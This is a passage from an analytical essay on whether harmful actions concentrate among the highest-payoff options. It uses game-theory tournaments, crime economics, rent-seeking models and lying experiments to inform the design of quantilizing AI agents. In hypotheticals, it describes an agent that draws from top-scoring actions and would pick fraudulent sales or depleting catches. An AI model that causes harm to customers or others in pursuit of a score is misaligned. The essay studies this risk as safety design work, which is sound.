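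Axelrod had advised players to be nice, to retaliate but forgive, not to envy the opponent's score and not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues keep the advice about reciprocity, and they keep niceness for long matches or matches without accidents. But they find that winners are often clever and a little envious, and that in most kinds of tournament the winner cooperates about as often as the average strategy. Such a winner also defects about as often as average, so R(q) is near 1 at the very top. That is well above Axelrod's 0.18, but it does not support the idea that harmful actions are overrepresented among those with the highest payoffs.

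### Extortion and collusion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that seemed to reward exploitation. These "zero-determinant" strategies force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and an extortionate strategy might ensure that its own gain above that is always three times the opponent's. Against a player who always cooperates, it would cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and score 3.73 points a round, while its victim scored 1.91. Retaliating would only lower the victim's score further.

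When two extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing. They therefore get 1 point a round instead of the 3 they could have had. An extortioner also gets 1 point a round against tit for tat, which keeps the two players' averages equal. So an extortioner does at least as well as each opponent it faces but still ranks far down in the tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these strategies fail because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with strong opponents. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous one that cooperated 93% of the time came first.

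Collusion worked better in a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, described in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). A team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise each other and worked together to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top three places. If nobody else colluded, R(1.3%) for collusion was 233/60, or about 3.9, the highest value possible when 60 of 233 entries collude. The rules allowed multiple entries, but the tactic arguably broke the spirit of a game about two prisoners who can't communicate.

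### When nobody can retaliate

Cooperation pays in these tournaments because the players meet again. In Axelrod's second tournament, the chance that a match would end after any given move was about 0.3%. Glynatsi and Knight varied this chance and found that strategies that mostly defect took the top ranks once it reached about 10%. Matches then last ten rounds on average. An average of three is enough to make cooperation the best reply to tit for tat, but a mixed field contains many players who are easier to exploit than tit for tat. In their matches of fixed length, two of the 15 best strategies knew when the match would end and defected in the last two rounds, when the opponent had little or no time to respond.

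Many real dealings resemble that last round. A tourist who overpays for a taxi will probably never see the driver again, and the victim of an anonymous online fraud may not know whom to blame. Reputation and the law can replace retaliation, but only if somebody can identify the person responsible.

The result depends just as much on whether we rank individual moves or whole programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can get 5 points in a round only by defecting against a cooperator, so the highest-scoring moves in the second tournament were all defections. About 25% of all moves were defections, so R(q) is 4, the maximum, for any q small enough to include only the 5-point moves. Ranking whole programs by their average score gives 0.41 for the same tournament. A quantilizer that chose one move at a time by its immediate payoff would not benefit from honesty's long-run advantage.

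### Crime as a poor living

Criminology provides a separate reason to expect harmful actions to be among those with the lowest payoffs. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi define crime as the use of force or fraud in pursuit of self-interest. They argue that most crime comes from low self-control, a tendency to pursue immediate gains and ignore later consequences. In their account, a typical crime takes little skill or planning and gains the offender little. A burglar, for example, is likely to choose a nearby house that looks empty and take whatever is easy to carry.

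Low self-control also makes it hard to finish school, keep a job or save money, so the people who commit the most crimes seldom reach positions where they could steal a lot. Gottfredson and Hirschi extended this argument to white-collar crime, which they expected to be fairly rare because employers tend to give responsible jobs to people with self-control.

In Becker's model, people who earn more need a larger gain to make a crime worthwhile, because they have more to lose. Suppose that anyone convicted of fraud loses ten years' pay and that the chance of conviction is 5%. For someone who earns 20,000 a year, the expected loss of pay is 10,000, so a fraud that brings in less than that isn't worth the risk. For someone who earns 200,000, the expected loss is 100,000.

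The well-paid employee has a good reason not to fiddle expenses, but any fraud still worth committing must bring in more than 100,000. If the amount an employee could take grows in line with salary, as it may for a finance director, a higher salary deters fraud no better than a lower one.

Gottfredson and Hirschi could also be right about 98% of crimes without showing whether the highest-payoff actions are disproportionately harmful. If the other 2% were frauds large enough to reach the top 1% of payoffs, R(1%) would still be about 2.

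### Do selfish people get ahead?

If harmful behaviour brought large benefits over a lifetime, we might expect selfish and aggressive people to be unusually successful. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking 457 people how much power they had at work, about 14 years after those people had taken personality tests as students at American universities. The researchers then repeated the study with another 214 people and also asked 540 of those people's co-workers.

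Disagreeable people had gained no more power than anyone else. Being one standard deviation more disagreeable was associated with having 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.020 more in the second (−0.12 to 0.15). The figures for extraversion were about 0.25 and 0.24, so the method could detect an effect of that size. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme.

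The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was linked to having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was linked to having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

We can convert these figures into a rough concentration ratio if we count the most disagreeable tenth of people as harmful, treat the first study's coefficient as a simple correlation, and assume that both traits follow a bell curve. About 12% of the most powerful 1% would then be in that tenth, which makes R(1%) about 1.2. At the upper end of the confidence interval, it would be about 1.8, out of a possible maximum of 10.

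That calculation assumes that the pattern in the whole sample continues to the very top, and we can't tell from the study whether it does. The top 1% of 457 people is four or five people. The participants were also about 38 years old on average, so few of them can have become the head of a large company.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined data from 92 samples for a review of research on psychopathy, published in 2019. In Medical Xpress (2018), Credé says that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that there is no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths. The abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, reports that the tendencies were weakly linked to becoming a leader among men and largely unrelated to it among women. It also reports small departures from a straight-line relationship, which are another reason not to assume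 that the average pattern holds at the top.

Even a weak link can matter when q is small. If the correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership were 0.1, an illustrative figure, and both followed a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1% of people would be nearly twice as common among the top 1% of leaders as in the population. They would still make up only about 2% of those leaders. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, are more worried than Credé sounds. They conclude that organisations are failing to screen out potentially destructive men when choosing leaders.

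Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018), in *Generosity pays*, found in both American and European data that prosocial people, those inclined to help others, tend to earn more than selfish people. They used four surveys covering nearly 60,000 people, according to Dolan (2018), in *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*. People who were more generous at one point also tended to have larger rises in income over the following years, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from rich people having more to give away. Most of the 400 other adults the researchers asked expected selfish people to earn more.

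The highest incomes, however, went to moderately prosocial people, not the most generous. Junhui Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants. People of higher social class were only slightly more prosocial, according to PsyPost.

With 60,000 people, the top 1% of earners would number about 600, enough to examine separately. But the surveys measured generosity with questions about behavior such as giving to charity, volunteering and offering a seat on the bus. The answers don't establish whether someone cheats investors or anyone else.

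## The view that it depends on the rules and on what is scored

A third view is that R(q) depends on which activities pay well in a particular society and, for a quantilizer, on what the designer scores, so it has no typical value for human action in general. For example, the surveys in which generous people earned more covered the United States and Europe, where business owners can usually rely on courts to enforce contracts. The same generosity might be ruinous in a country whose judges take bribes.

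In one sense this view is true by definition, because calculating R(q) requires a base distribution and a score, and changing either can change the result. But the view matters only if the changes are large. If R(1%) were between 1 and 2 in nearly every society and under nearly every sensible score, a designer could ignore the differences.

### Ambition and the rules of the game

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defines entrepreneurs as people who are inventive about gaining wealth, power or prestige. They include people who invent machines and people who find new ways to profit from lawsuits. He assumes that every society has entrepreneurs and that many of them don't much mind whether their work benefits anybody else. But the "rules of the game", the laws and customs that determine the rewards for each activity, vary. Depending on those rules, entrepreneurs may go into productive work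 such as innovation, unproductive work such as seeking a royal monopoly, or destructive work such as private war.

His evidence is historical. Upper-class Romans could respectably make money from land, loans and public office, but not from trade or industry, which they left largely to freed slaves. Cicero, who was known for his honesty, made 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits from governing the province of Cilicia. He once said that 600,000 a year was enough to live in luxury. The Romans had the water mill from the first century BC, but there is little sign that they used it much before the third century AD.

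In imperial China, the greatest rewards went to men who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Their salaries as officials were low, and they recovered the cost of their education from the people they governed. The barons of early medieval Europe got rich by seizing each other's land and castles. Later, the church and stronger governments curbed private war, and towns won protection from arbitrary taxes. Water mills then became a common source of income, and by the early fourteenth century 68 of them stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris.

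Baumol doesn't present this evidence as conclusive. He relied on other people's histories and notes that historians dispute many of the episodes. The examples also leave out people who failed. William Marshal, the fourth son of a minor noble, became one of the wealthiest men in England through his military success, but Baumol doesn't count the younger sons who went to war and gained nothing.

Even if Baumol is right, rules that make harm profitable need not produce a high R(q), because they also make harm common. Suppose a quarter of the nobles in a warlike country live by plunder, including all of the richest 1%. R(1%) is then only 4. In a peaceful country where 0.5% of people live by theft, including 5% of the richest 1%, R(1%) is 10. A quantilizer that imitated the richest 1% of the warlike nobles would do harm every time, but R(1%) is lower in their country because many of the other nobles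 do harm too.

### Where the most talented people go

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, developed a similar idea independently and turned it into a model. Each person has a level of ability, A, and an employee earns w × A, where w is the wage for one unit of ability. Someone who starts a firm instead earns a profit of

s·A·F(H) − w·H

where s is the current level of technology, H is the total ability of the employees and F(H) is how production depends on them. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, leaving a profit of 40. An owner with twice the ability would sell 200 with the same staff and make 140, which is 3.5 times as much. An employee with twice the ability earns only twice as much, so the ablest people do better running firms than working for them.

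People in the model can also become rent seekers, who take wealth from others instead of creating it. Rent seekers take a fixed share of all firms' profits through bribes, taxes and fees, and the abler ones get more of it. They can also hire staff. The ablest people choose whichever of the two activities they can expand further before extra staff stop being worth their wages. The next ablest choose the other activity, and everyone else becomes an employee.

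In the model, abler people always earn more, so ranking people by payoff is the same as ranking them by ability. Suppose 2% of people are rent seekers, 3% are entrepreneurs, and only the rent seekers are harmful. If rent seeking is easier to expand, the rent seekers are the top 2% of earners and R(1%) is 50, the highest value possible with a 2% base rate. If firms are easier to expand, the entrepreneurs are the top 3% and R(1%) is zero.

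Reducing the share of profits that rent seekers can take does not change who is at the top, because the least able rent seekers leave first. If rent seekers fell from 2% of the population to 1%, R(1%) would rise from 50 to 100, even though the society would be less corrupt.

The model simplifies by assuming only one kind of ability, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that few jobs consist purely of rent seeking. A financial trader, for example, mostly takes money from less astute traders but also makes prices more accurate. They still think that rent seeking has usually been the better career for talented people. An inventor gains part of one market for a while, whereas an official or a general may get hold of a whole country's accumulated wealth.

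To test whether this matters for growth, they used the share of college students studying law in 1970 as a rough measure of rent seeking, and the share studying engineering as a measure of entrepreneurship. Across 91 countries, an extra 10 percentage points of students in engineering went with growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1985. An extra 10 points in law went with growth about 0.3 points a year slower, but that could easily be chance. Both figures were roughly twice as large in the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, though the law figure was still uncertain.

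Controlling for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval eliminated the link between engineering and growth in the full sample. In the subset of 55 countries, that link shrank by more than half, while the link between law and growth became slightly stronger. Growth may also attract people to engineering instead of resulting from it. The data don't include anyone's earnings, so they can't show whether rent seekers earned the most.

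### Who wants to work for the government?

The best support for this view is the contrast between two experiments with students. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) tested 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so a very high total suggests lying. About a third reported totals that an honest person would reach only about 1% of the time.

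Of the students, 43% wanted a government job. Students whose totals were one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to want one. Those with above-median totals were 6.3 points more likely to than those below the median, though this estimate is less certain. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had tracked through surprise visits. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.5 points less likely to be at work, which suggests that the task captures something relevant to corruption. But students' behavior in a different game, in which they could mislead each other for money, did not predict whether they wanted a government job.

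In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen to guess the results of 40 dice rolls and to report each guess after seeing the roll. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight job types lied an estimated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

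Pay seems to explain part of the Danish result. The dishonest students were especially keen on finance, by far the best-paid option. Barfort and colleagues also asked students to choose between a public and a private job, while varying the difference in pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more a month, students who chose it lied 43% of the time, compared with 31% for those who chose the public job. The gap narrowed as public pay rose, and reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. The figures for the largest differences in pay are imprecise, because few students chose the worse-paid job.

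These results fit Baumol's account, but India and Denmark differ in many ways besides corruption. Hanna and Wang also cite an experiment with 60 Indonesian students that found no link between behaviour in a bribery game and wanting a government job.

Another interpretation would undermine the view that there is no general answer. In India, students with high dice totals expected higher wages in their first jobs, and in Denmark the dishonest students preferred the best-paid industry. Perhaps dishonest people everywhere take the jobs where they expect to make the most money, and the rules only determine whether those jobs are in a ministry or a bank. If so, they would tend to be overrepresented among high earners in both countries, but they would not necessarily do much harm, since a bank with good controls may give them little opportunity.

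In any case, the differences are small. If all the best-paid jobs in India were in government, and every student who wanted one had an equal chance of getting it, about 54% of the people in those jobs would have above-median dice totals, compared with 50% of all students, a ratio of 1.07. If the best-paid Danish jobs all went to students who ranked public administration lower, those people would lie about 1.10 times as often as the average student.

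Stated preferences are a reasonable guide to the sector someone will enter. They were good predictors of jobs for the 155 Danish students who had started work by the end of 2017. But they don't predict who will rise to the top of a sector or how much that person can take. Murphy and colleagues report that people in India paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for posts that let them allocate supposedly free water to farmers. A few posts like that could affect R(1%) more than the average honesty of civil service applicants does.

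### The same actions under a different score

Changing a society's rules can take generations, but a designer can change a score at once. A chart can show why this matters, with a dot for every action, placed further right for a higher score and further up for greater harm.

One possible chart of actions shows payoff increasing to the right and harm increasing upward. Most actions cluster at the lower left, where they are mediocre and harmless. A smaller number have higher payoffs and still do little harm. Among the very few actions with the highest payoffs, harm rises steeply. Monthly sales might follow this pattern. Most good months come from hard work and knowing the products, but the few record months come from signing customers up without their consent.

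Suppose there are 100,000 such months and the top 100 are all fraudulent. With q = 1%, a quantilizer draws from the top 1,000 and picks a fraudulent month 10% of the time. All the harm is in that top 1%, so R(1%) reaches its upper bound of 1/q, or 100, even though 90% of the choices are harmless. Lowering q to 0.1% makes every choice fraudulent, while raising it to 10% reduces the fraudulent share to 1% but means the agent sells less. The designer could instead let the agent draw from every month within 10% of the record. That would exclude the mediocre months, but it might leave only the fraudulent ones.

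On a different chart, the dots rise steadily from left to right, and no action both scores high and does little harm. For example, boats might be fishing in a badly depleted bay, with each trip scored by the weight of its catch. Every large catch removes fish that the stock needs to recover. If the damage is proportional to the catch, the harm share S(q) is the top trips' share of the total catch. If the top 1% of trips land 5% of the fish, R(1%) is 5.

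That is a twentieth of the ratio for the sales months, yet the fishing score is much worse. The designer needs a different score, because the agent can do less damage only by catching less, and changing q doesn't solve that problem.

A different score would also help in the sales example. If the designer counted only sales that customers had not cancelled within a year, most of the fraudulent months would probably fall to the bottom of the ranking. R(1%) could drop from 100 to nearly zero without any change in behavior.

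### Where the three views part

The three views disagree partly because they rank different things and partly because they make different assumptions about what happens at the top. Five points matter most:

- Whether to use gross or net payoff. Harmful acts look more profitable before subtracting punishment, guilt and lost reputation. A Roman merchant might likewise rank high by wealth but much lower if the ranking included social standing.

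- Whether harmful acts reach higher extremes than honest ones. Averages, such as those that researchers have estimated for drug dealers in Chicago and Managua, can't answer this alone.

- How much successful cheating goes unseen. Suppose 50 of the top 1,000 actions are harmful, along with 950 of the other 99,000, so that R(1%) is 5. If investigators discover half of the harmful acts lower down but only a fifth of those at the top, they will calculate a ratio of about 2. They could also err in the other direction if they examine winners more closely than everyone else.

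- How large the harms are. If each of those 50 acts does ten times as much damage as one lower down, the top 1% accounts for 34% of the total harm, and R(1%) is 34 instead of 5.

- Whether human payoffs can stand in for a designer's score. A customs officer who takes bribes to let goods through may be very well paid, but would rank low if the score were the amount of duty collected. Data on who gets rich are useful for predicting a quantilizer's behaviour only if its score rewards roughly the same actions.

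## Does crime pay best at the top of the earnings scale?

Most criminals earn about as much as an ordinary worker or less, but a few earn a great deal. R(1%) depends mainly on those few, and researchers know less about them than about any other criminals. The estimates below use a person's income as the payoff, and count criminal income as harmful and lawful income as harmless.

### Chicago and Managua

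*Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?* (Rodgers, 2017) compares drug dealing in Chicago with drug dealing in Managua, Nicaragua. The Chicago figures come from monthly accounts kept by the leader of a gang that sold crack cocaine. The economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained four years of these accounts from a former gang member.

The gang was one of about 100 in a larger organisation. Each local gang had a leader, three officers and a few dozen foot-soldiers, who sold the drugs on the street. The local leaders paid tribute to about 16 central leaders. Monthly pay per person, in 1995 dollars, was roughly as follows:

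| Rank | Number in the organisation | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central leaders | 16 | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| Local leaders | 100 | $4,200 | $10,900 |
| Officers | 300 | $870 | $1,100 |
| Foot-soldiers | 3,000 | $140 | $470 |

The accounts don't record the central leaders' pay, so the estimate in the table assumes that the other gangs paid similar tribute, that three-quarters of it was profit and that the central leaders shared that profit equally.

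Foot-soldiers worked about 20 hours a week and earned less than the minimum wage for most of the period. At any time, nearly half of them also had a legal job. The accounts probably understate everyone's income, because the leader took payments off the books and the sellers kept some of the drugs or money. Adjusted for this, average pay across all ranks rose from $5.90 to $11.10 an hour over the period. A foot-soldier could have earned about $4 an hour after tax in a legal job.

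Members took large risks for this small premium. One who stayed for all four years had about a one in four chance of being killed, and could expect two injuries and six arrests. Before the gang took over a rival's territory, its members earned on average about $108 a month more than they would have in legal work, and faced a 0.4% chance of death each month. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that they valued their lives at about $26,000. Other calculations gave values between $7,500 and $110,000. Someone who valued their life at $1 million would have wanted more than $4,000 extra a month to take the same risk.

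Levitt and Venkatesh compared the gang to a tournament, in which people accept low pay for a small chance of a large prize. By the fourth year, a local leader made about $130,000 a year, roughly three times the median American family income and a little more than the average owner of a legal franchise made.

These numbers limit how high R(1%) could be for the organisation. No officer or foot-soldier came near the top 1% of American earners. The 116 leaders made up 3.4% of the organisation's 3,416 core members, so R(1%) would be 3.4 if all of them were in the top 1%, and about 0.5 if only the central leaders were. These figures are based on gross pay and don't account for imprisonment, though about a third of the central leaders were in prison at any one time.

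In Managua, drug dealing paid far better than ordinary work at every rank. *Drug booms and busts* (2017), another paper by Rodgers, follows 29 dealers in a poor neighbourhood where Rodgers had done fieldwork since 1996. In 2002, the median local wage was about $100 a month. The 19 street sellers made $350 to $600 a month, and the nine dealers who sold from their houses made $1,050 to $2,400. Rodgers had no direct figure for their supplier's income, but the supplier owned two houses and ten cars, eight of them taxis.

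Rodgers attributes the contrast with Chicago partly to the labour market. Dealing in Managua was also more of a specialist job, and the trade was less centralised, so no large organisation above the neighbourhood collected tribute.

If lawful jobs in the neighbourhood rarely paid more than $350, the dealers would have filled the top of the local earnings ranking, and R(q) would have been close to its maximum. The same dealers would have ranked lower among all Nicaraguans, including landowners and executives.

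The supplier cut most of the local dealers out of the trade within a few years, and by 2016 five of the 29 were dead and six were in prison. One of the most successful street sellers went from making about $600 a month in 2002 to no more than $100 in 2014, when he was smoking much of his stock. Dealing would therefore rank much lower by income over a whole career than by income in 2002.

### What prisoners say they earned

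One gang and one neighbourhood can't show how criminals in general compare with other people. In 1978 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveyed 2,190 inmates of jails and prisons in California, Michigan and Texas, asking how much they had made from crime in a typical month before they were locked up. Two analyses of this survey reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Does Crime Pay?*, Wilson and Abrahamse (1992) made their own estimates of what prisoners had earned from crime and found that most of the prisoners believed they had made much more than they had. Crime paid less than legal work would have for most offenders with a middling crime rate, and more for most of those with a high rate. But the more crimes people committed, the less they earned for each day they spent in prison. Wilson and Abrahamse concluded that these criminals were opportunists who thought little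 about the future.

To reduce errors, they left out the extremes. Their "high-rate" group ran from the 50th to the 90th percentile of crime rates, so it excluded the most active tenth of offenders. That is sensible for describing a typical criminal, but it removes many of the people who might be in the top 1% of earners.

Robitaille (2004), in *À qui profite le crime ?*, used figures from the 1,260 prisoners who reported a usable income from crime. In 2002 dollars, the median was $2,483 a month and the mean was $4,376. A quarter of the prisoners made less than $830, and a quarter made more than $5,500. The median pay of a single man in the United States in 2002 was about $2,617 a month, and just over 49% of the prisoners had made more than that from crime. The comparison is approximate because the prisoners' incomes date from the 1970s and were adjusted for inflation.

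If 49% of offenders are in the top half of earners, R(50%) is about 0.98, so there is no sign that offenders are concentrated in that half. Signs of concentration appear higher up the earnings scale, because criminal incomes vary more than lawful ones.

To estimate how much it changes, suppose single men's pay follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the median above and a standard deviation of 0.8. A man then needs about $16,800 a month to be in the top 1%. The prisoners' median and upper quartile imply a standard deviation of about 1.18 for the upper half of their incomes. If that pattern continues to the top, 5.2% of them made more than $16,800, so R(1%) is about 5 as long as offenders are a small part of the population. The highest-earning quarter of prisoners averaged $11,964 a month, which would be at about the 97th percentile of single men's pay on the same assumptions.

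This is the boom-or-bust pattern described earlier. The estimate depends heavily on how unequal lawful pay is. R(1%) would be about 15 with the standard deviation of 0.5 used earlier for Swiss wages, but American pay is more unequal than that.

It also depends on which answers to count. RAND's researchers had marked 124 answers as outside the permitted range, presumably because they were too high, and Robitaille dropped these as possible exaggerations. Another 504 prisoners said they had made nothing from crime. Robitaille left them out as well, which makes sense in a study of criminal success. But someone who assaults a stranger for no money has still done harm, and belongs at the bottom of the ranking. The effect of each choice on the estimate is large:

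| Treatment of the answers | R(1%) |
|---|---|
| The 1,260 reported incomes | about 5 |
| The same, less income lost while in prison | about 4 |
| With the 504 who made nothing | about 4 |
| With the 124 out-of-range answers, if all were true and above $16,800 | about 14 |

The row on prison uses Robitaille's estimates of how much of their time offenders spent locked up. Adjusting for that time reduces income by 13% in the lowest-earning quarter and 19% in the highest. The row leaves out the misery of prison, so a full figure for net payoff would be lower.

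The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and Abrahamse sorted offenders by how many crimes they committed, but Robitaille found that careful planning predicted income better than the number of crimes did, so the most active offenders are often not the highest earners. Those who earned most had served only slightly longer sentences than those who earned least, averaging 878 days against 789. They were also more likely to be convicted again within three years of release (55% against 39%), as one would expect if they had found crime worthwhile.

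### How far to trust the figures

Nguyen and Loughran (2017), in *On the Reliability and Validity of Self-Reported Illegal Earnings*, checked whether offenders' reports of their illegal income are consistent. They used two surveys carried out more than 30 years apart. One followed teenagers convicted of serious offences in Phoenix and Philadelphia, and the other adults with a poor employment record in an American job programme. Different measures of illegal income agreed reasonably well within each survey and between them.

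According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, the young offenders reported making an average of $1,470 a week from crime, and the people in the job programme reported $914. The reports were acceptably consistent, according to the site, once the researchers had excluded very high and very low amounts. Consistent reports can still be inaccurate, since a person might double the true figure every time.

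At least for the young offenders, the $914 weekly rate counts only weeks with illegal work, so multiplying it by 52 to get $47,500 would overstate their yearly income. *The Returns to Criminal Capital* (Loughran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) describes how interviewers went through a calendar with each person and recorded how much they had made illegally each month and how many weeks they had worked at it. The weekly rate is the first number divided by the second. Of 1,354 young offenders, only 496 reported any illegal pay over three years, and more than half of those reported it in just one six-month period.

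Loughran and colleagues also warn that people who could make little from crime may never take it up, so the averages overstate what crime would pay a typical person. This affects estimates of how tempting crime is, but it doesn't bias R(q), because the crimes people pass up aren't in the base distribution. The missing weeks matter more, because someone who makes $1,470 in one week and nothing for the next ten ranks near the top by weekly earnings but near the bottom by annual earnings.

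### Does more harmful crime pay more?

All these estimates count every offender as equally harmful, so they are too low if the best-paid criminals are also the most violent.

Robitaille found that offenders who had committed at least one violent act made $688 a month more than the others, after allowing for age, education, planning, how often they offended and several other factors. Among the violent offenders, those who committed more assaults also made more money. Robitaille suggests that violence may help criminals settle disputes, deter informers and keep competitors away. The link could also arise because larger sums lead to more fights.

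The difference is modest. About two-fifths of the offenders in the main analysis had been violent. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, violent offenders would be about 1.3 times as common among the top 1% of criminal earners as among all criminal earners. If every top earner were violent, the ratio would be 2.4. Planning mattered more than violence. Offenders who scouted targets, checked for alarms and arranged a buyer in advance earned more, while those who said they committed crimes for excitement earned less.

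Robitaille found no clear difference between types of crime after accounting for these other factors, but Nguyen and Loughran found that some types paid better than others, with the same ranking in both of their surveys. Neither result is about how much harm each type does.

Evidence from the Mafia suggests that the most lucrative crime may involve skills other than violence. In *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations*, Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni (2016) searched the 1940 census for 712 Italian-American mobsters listed in Federal Bureau of Narcotics files and found 414. An extra year of schooling was associated with about 8% more income for the mobsters, slightly less than for their neighbours. The return on schooling was about three times as high for mobsters who ran illegal businesses or committed white-collar crimes as for those involved in robbery, murder and other violent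 crimes.

A higher return on schooling suggests that the businessmen's work rewarded the same abilities as a legal business, but it doesn't prove that they earned more than the gunmen. The businessmen weren't necessarily less harmful, since a protection racket depends on the threat of violence even if somebody else carries it out.

The census also recorded house values, which help get around the problem that criminals hide their income. The mobsters reported about 20% less income than their neighbours, and many reported none. But those who owned a house had one worth 65% more than the average for white men of similar age in the same states. If house values had the same spread as American pay in the calculation above, mobsters would have been four to five times as common among the owners of the most valuable 1% of houses as among owners in general. That estimate is probably too high for the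 Mafia as a whole, because the Bureau's files favoured prominent members with many connections.

### Thieves and the price of copper

Another way to learn whether people commit crimes mainly for large gains is to track what they steal when prices change. *The Changing Returns to Crime* (Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin, 2019), the London study mentioned earlier, used monthly records from 2002 to 2012 and found that thefts of an item rose with its shop price.

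Thieves don't get shop prices, but if they can always sell a given item for about the same fraction of its price new, the amount they get will rise and fall with that price. For metals, Draca and colleagues could use the prices scrap dealers offered.

Most of the response came within three months. Better locks or changes in what people own are unlikely to explain this, because they would rarely follow prices so quickly. A national survey that includes crimes not reported to the police gave similar results, so the pattern probably didn't arise because victims are more likely to report the loss of something valuable. Price changes accounted for 10% to 15% of the fall in London's property crime over the period and for most of the rise in metal theft.

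Thieves favour high-gain crimes, as Becker expected, but for ordinary goods the preference is fairly weak. The estimates imply that doubling an item's price increases thefts of it by about 27%, so most thefts at the higher price would also have happened at the old one.

It also doesn't follow that thefts rank near the top when lawful actions are included. A thief who switches from cheap bicycles to expensive ones moves up among thieves but still earns much less than a surgeon. Draca and colleagues also limit their conclusions to property crime, because earlier research suggests that violent crime responds less to incentives.

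### The criminals nobody surveys

A survey of prisoners leaves out criminals who were skilled or lucky enough to stay free. Campaniello and colleagues worry that prison records select the least able criminals, and the Mafia data fit that concern. The 32 mobsters in prison at the time of the 1940 census averaged 6.8 years of schooling, compared with 7.7 for those who were free.

The RAND questionnaire also mostly covered crimes such as burglary and robbery, with little on illegal trade and commercial crime. The young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia were 21 on average, so they had had little time to rise in any criminal organisation. Even in Chicago and Managua, where the researchers had unusually good access, the incomes of the people at the very top are guesses. Executives who commit fraud hardly appear in any of these sources.

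A few rich criminals missing from the prison survey could change the answer considerably. R(1%) is about 5 in the survey because about 5% of the offenders earned enough to be in the top 1% nationally. If there were one very rich criminal at large for every 20 offenders surveyed, that share would rise to nearly 10%, and R(1%) to about 10.

But surveys of prisoners also miss people who break the law occasionally and gain little, such as shoplifters and employees who pilfer. If there are three of these people for every prisoner surveyed, and they count as equally harmful, R(1%) falls from 5 to 1.3. It is about 2.5 if both they and the rich criminals are included.

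These additions are invented, but they show that R(1%) could be close to 100, its 1/q bound, only if practically every offender were among the top 1% of earners. The Managua dealers may have come close to that within their own neighbourhood. In the American data, about half of the prisoners made less from crime than the median single man made from his job.

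## When people can lie for money, who takes the top rewards?

Prison surveys miss the criminals who never get caught, and the prisoners who answer may misstate their income. Some experiments on lying avoid both problems because the experimenter sets the odds of each payoff. If far more people claim the top payoff than would be expected by chance, some of them must be lying, though nobody can tell which ones. The harmful act here is a false claim, and the money claimed is again both the payoff and the score.

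### The private die roll

In the best-known task of this kind, from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, then worth about $0.80 each, and a 6 paid nothing. Students were told to roll more than once to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. A student could therefore lie by reporting a later roll, and the number left showing on the die did not prove what the first roll had been.

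These are the claims of the 389 students who were taking part for the first time:

| Payoff claimed (francs) | Share of students | Share if all were honest | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | −10.2 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | −9.5 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | −5.1 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | −4.1 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% | +10.6 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | +18.3 |

If nobody claimed less than they had rolled, everyone who rolled a 5 claimed five francs. They made up 16.7% of students. The other 18.3% of students who claimed five francs were lying, so 52% of the top claims were false.

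To get a concentration ratio, we also need the total number of lies. The smallest total that fits the table is 28.9% of students, made up of the 18.3% who lied to get five francs and the 10.6% who lied to get four. With that total, lies for the top payoff account for 63% of all lies. Since 35% of students claimed the top payoff, R(35%) is 63/35, or about 1.8, compared with a 1/q bound of about 2.9.

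Lowering q further doesn't change how often a quantilizer lies, because the top claims all pay the same. With q = 1%, it would pick one of them at random and lie 52% of the time, compared with 29% for the students. R(1%) is therefore also 1.8, although the 1/q bound rises to 100.

This calculation assumes that the rolls were perfectly even, though chance alone could easily move the share of 5s by two percentage points in either direction. It also assumes that no student who rolled a 5 claimed less in order to look honest. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) tested this in *Preferences for Truth-telling* by having 133 people draw a number on a computer, which let the researchers compare each claim with the actual draw. Nobody claimed less than they had drawn, but people may behave differently when no record of the draw exists.

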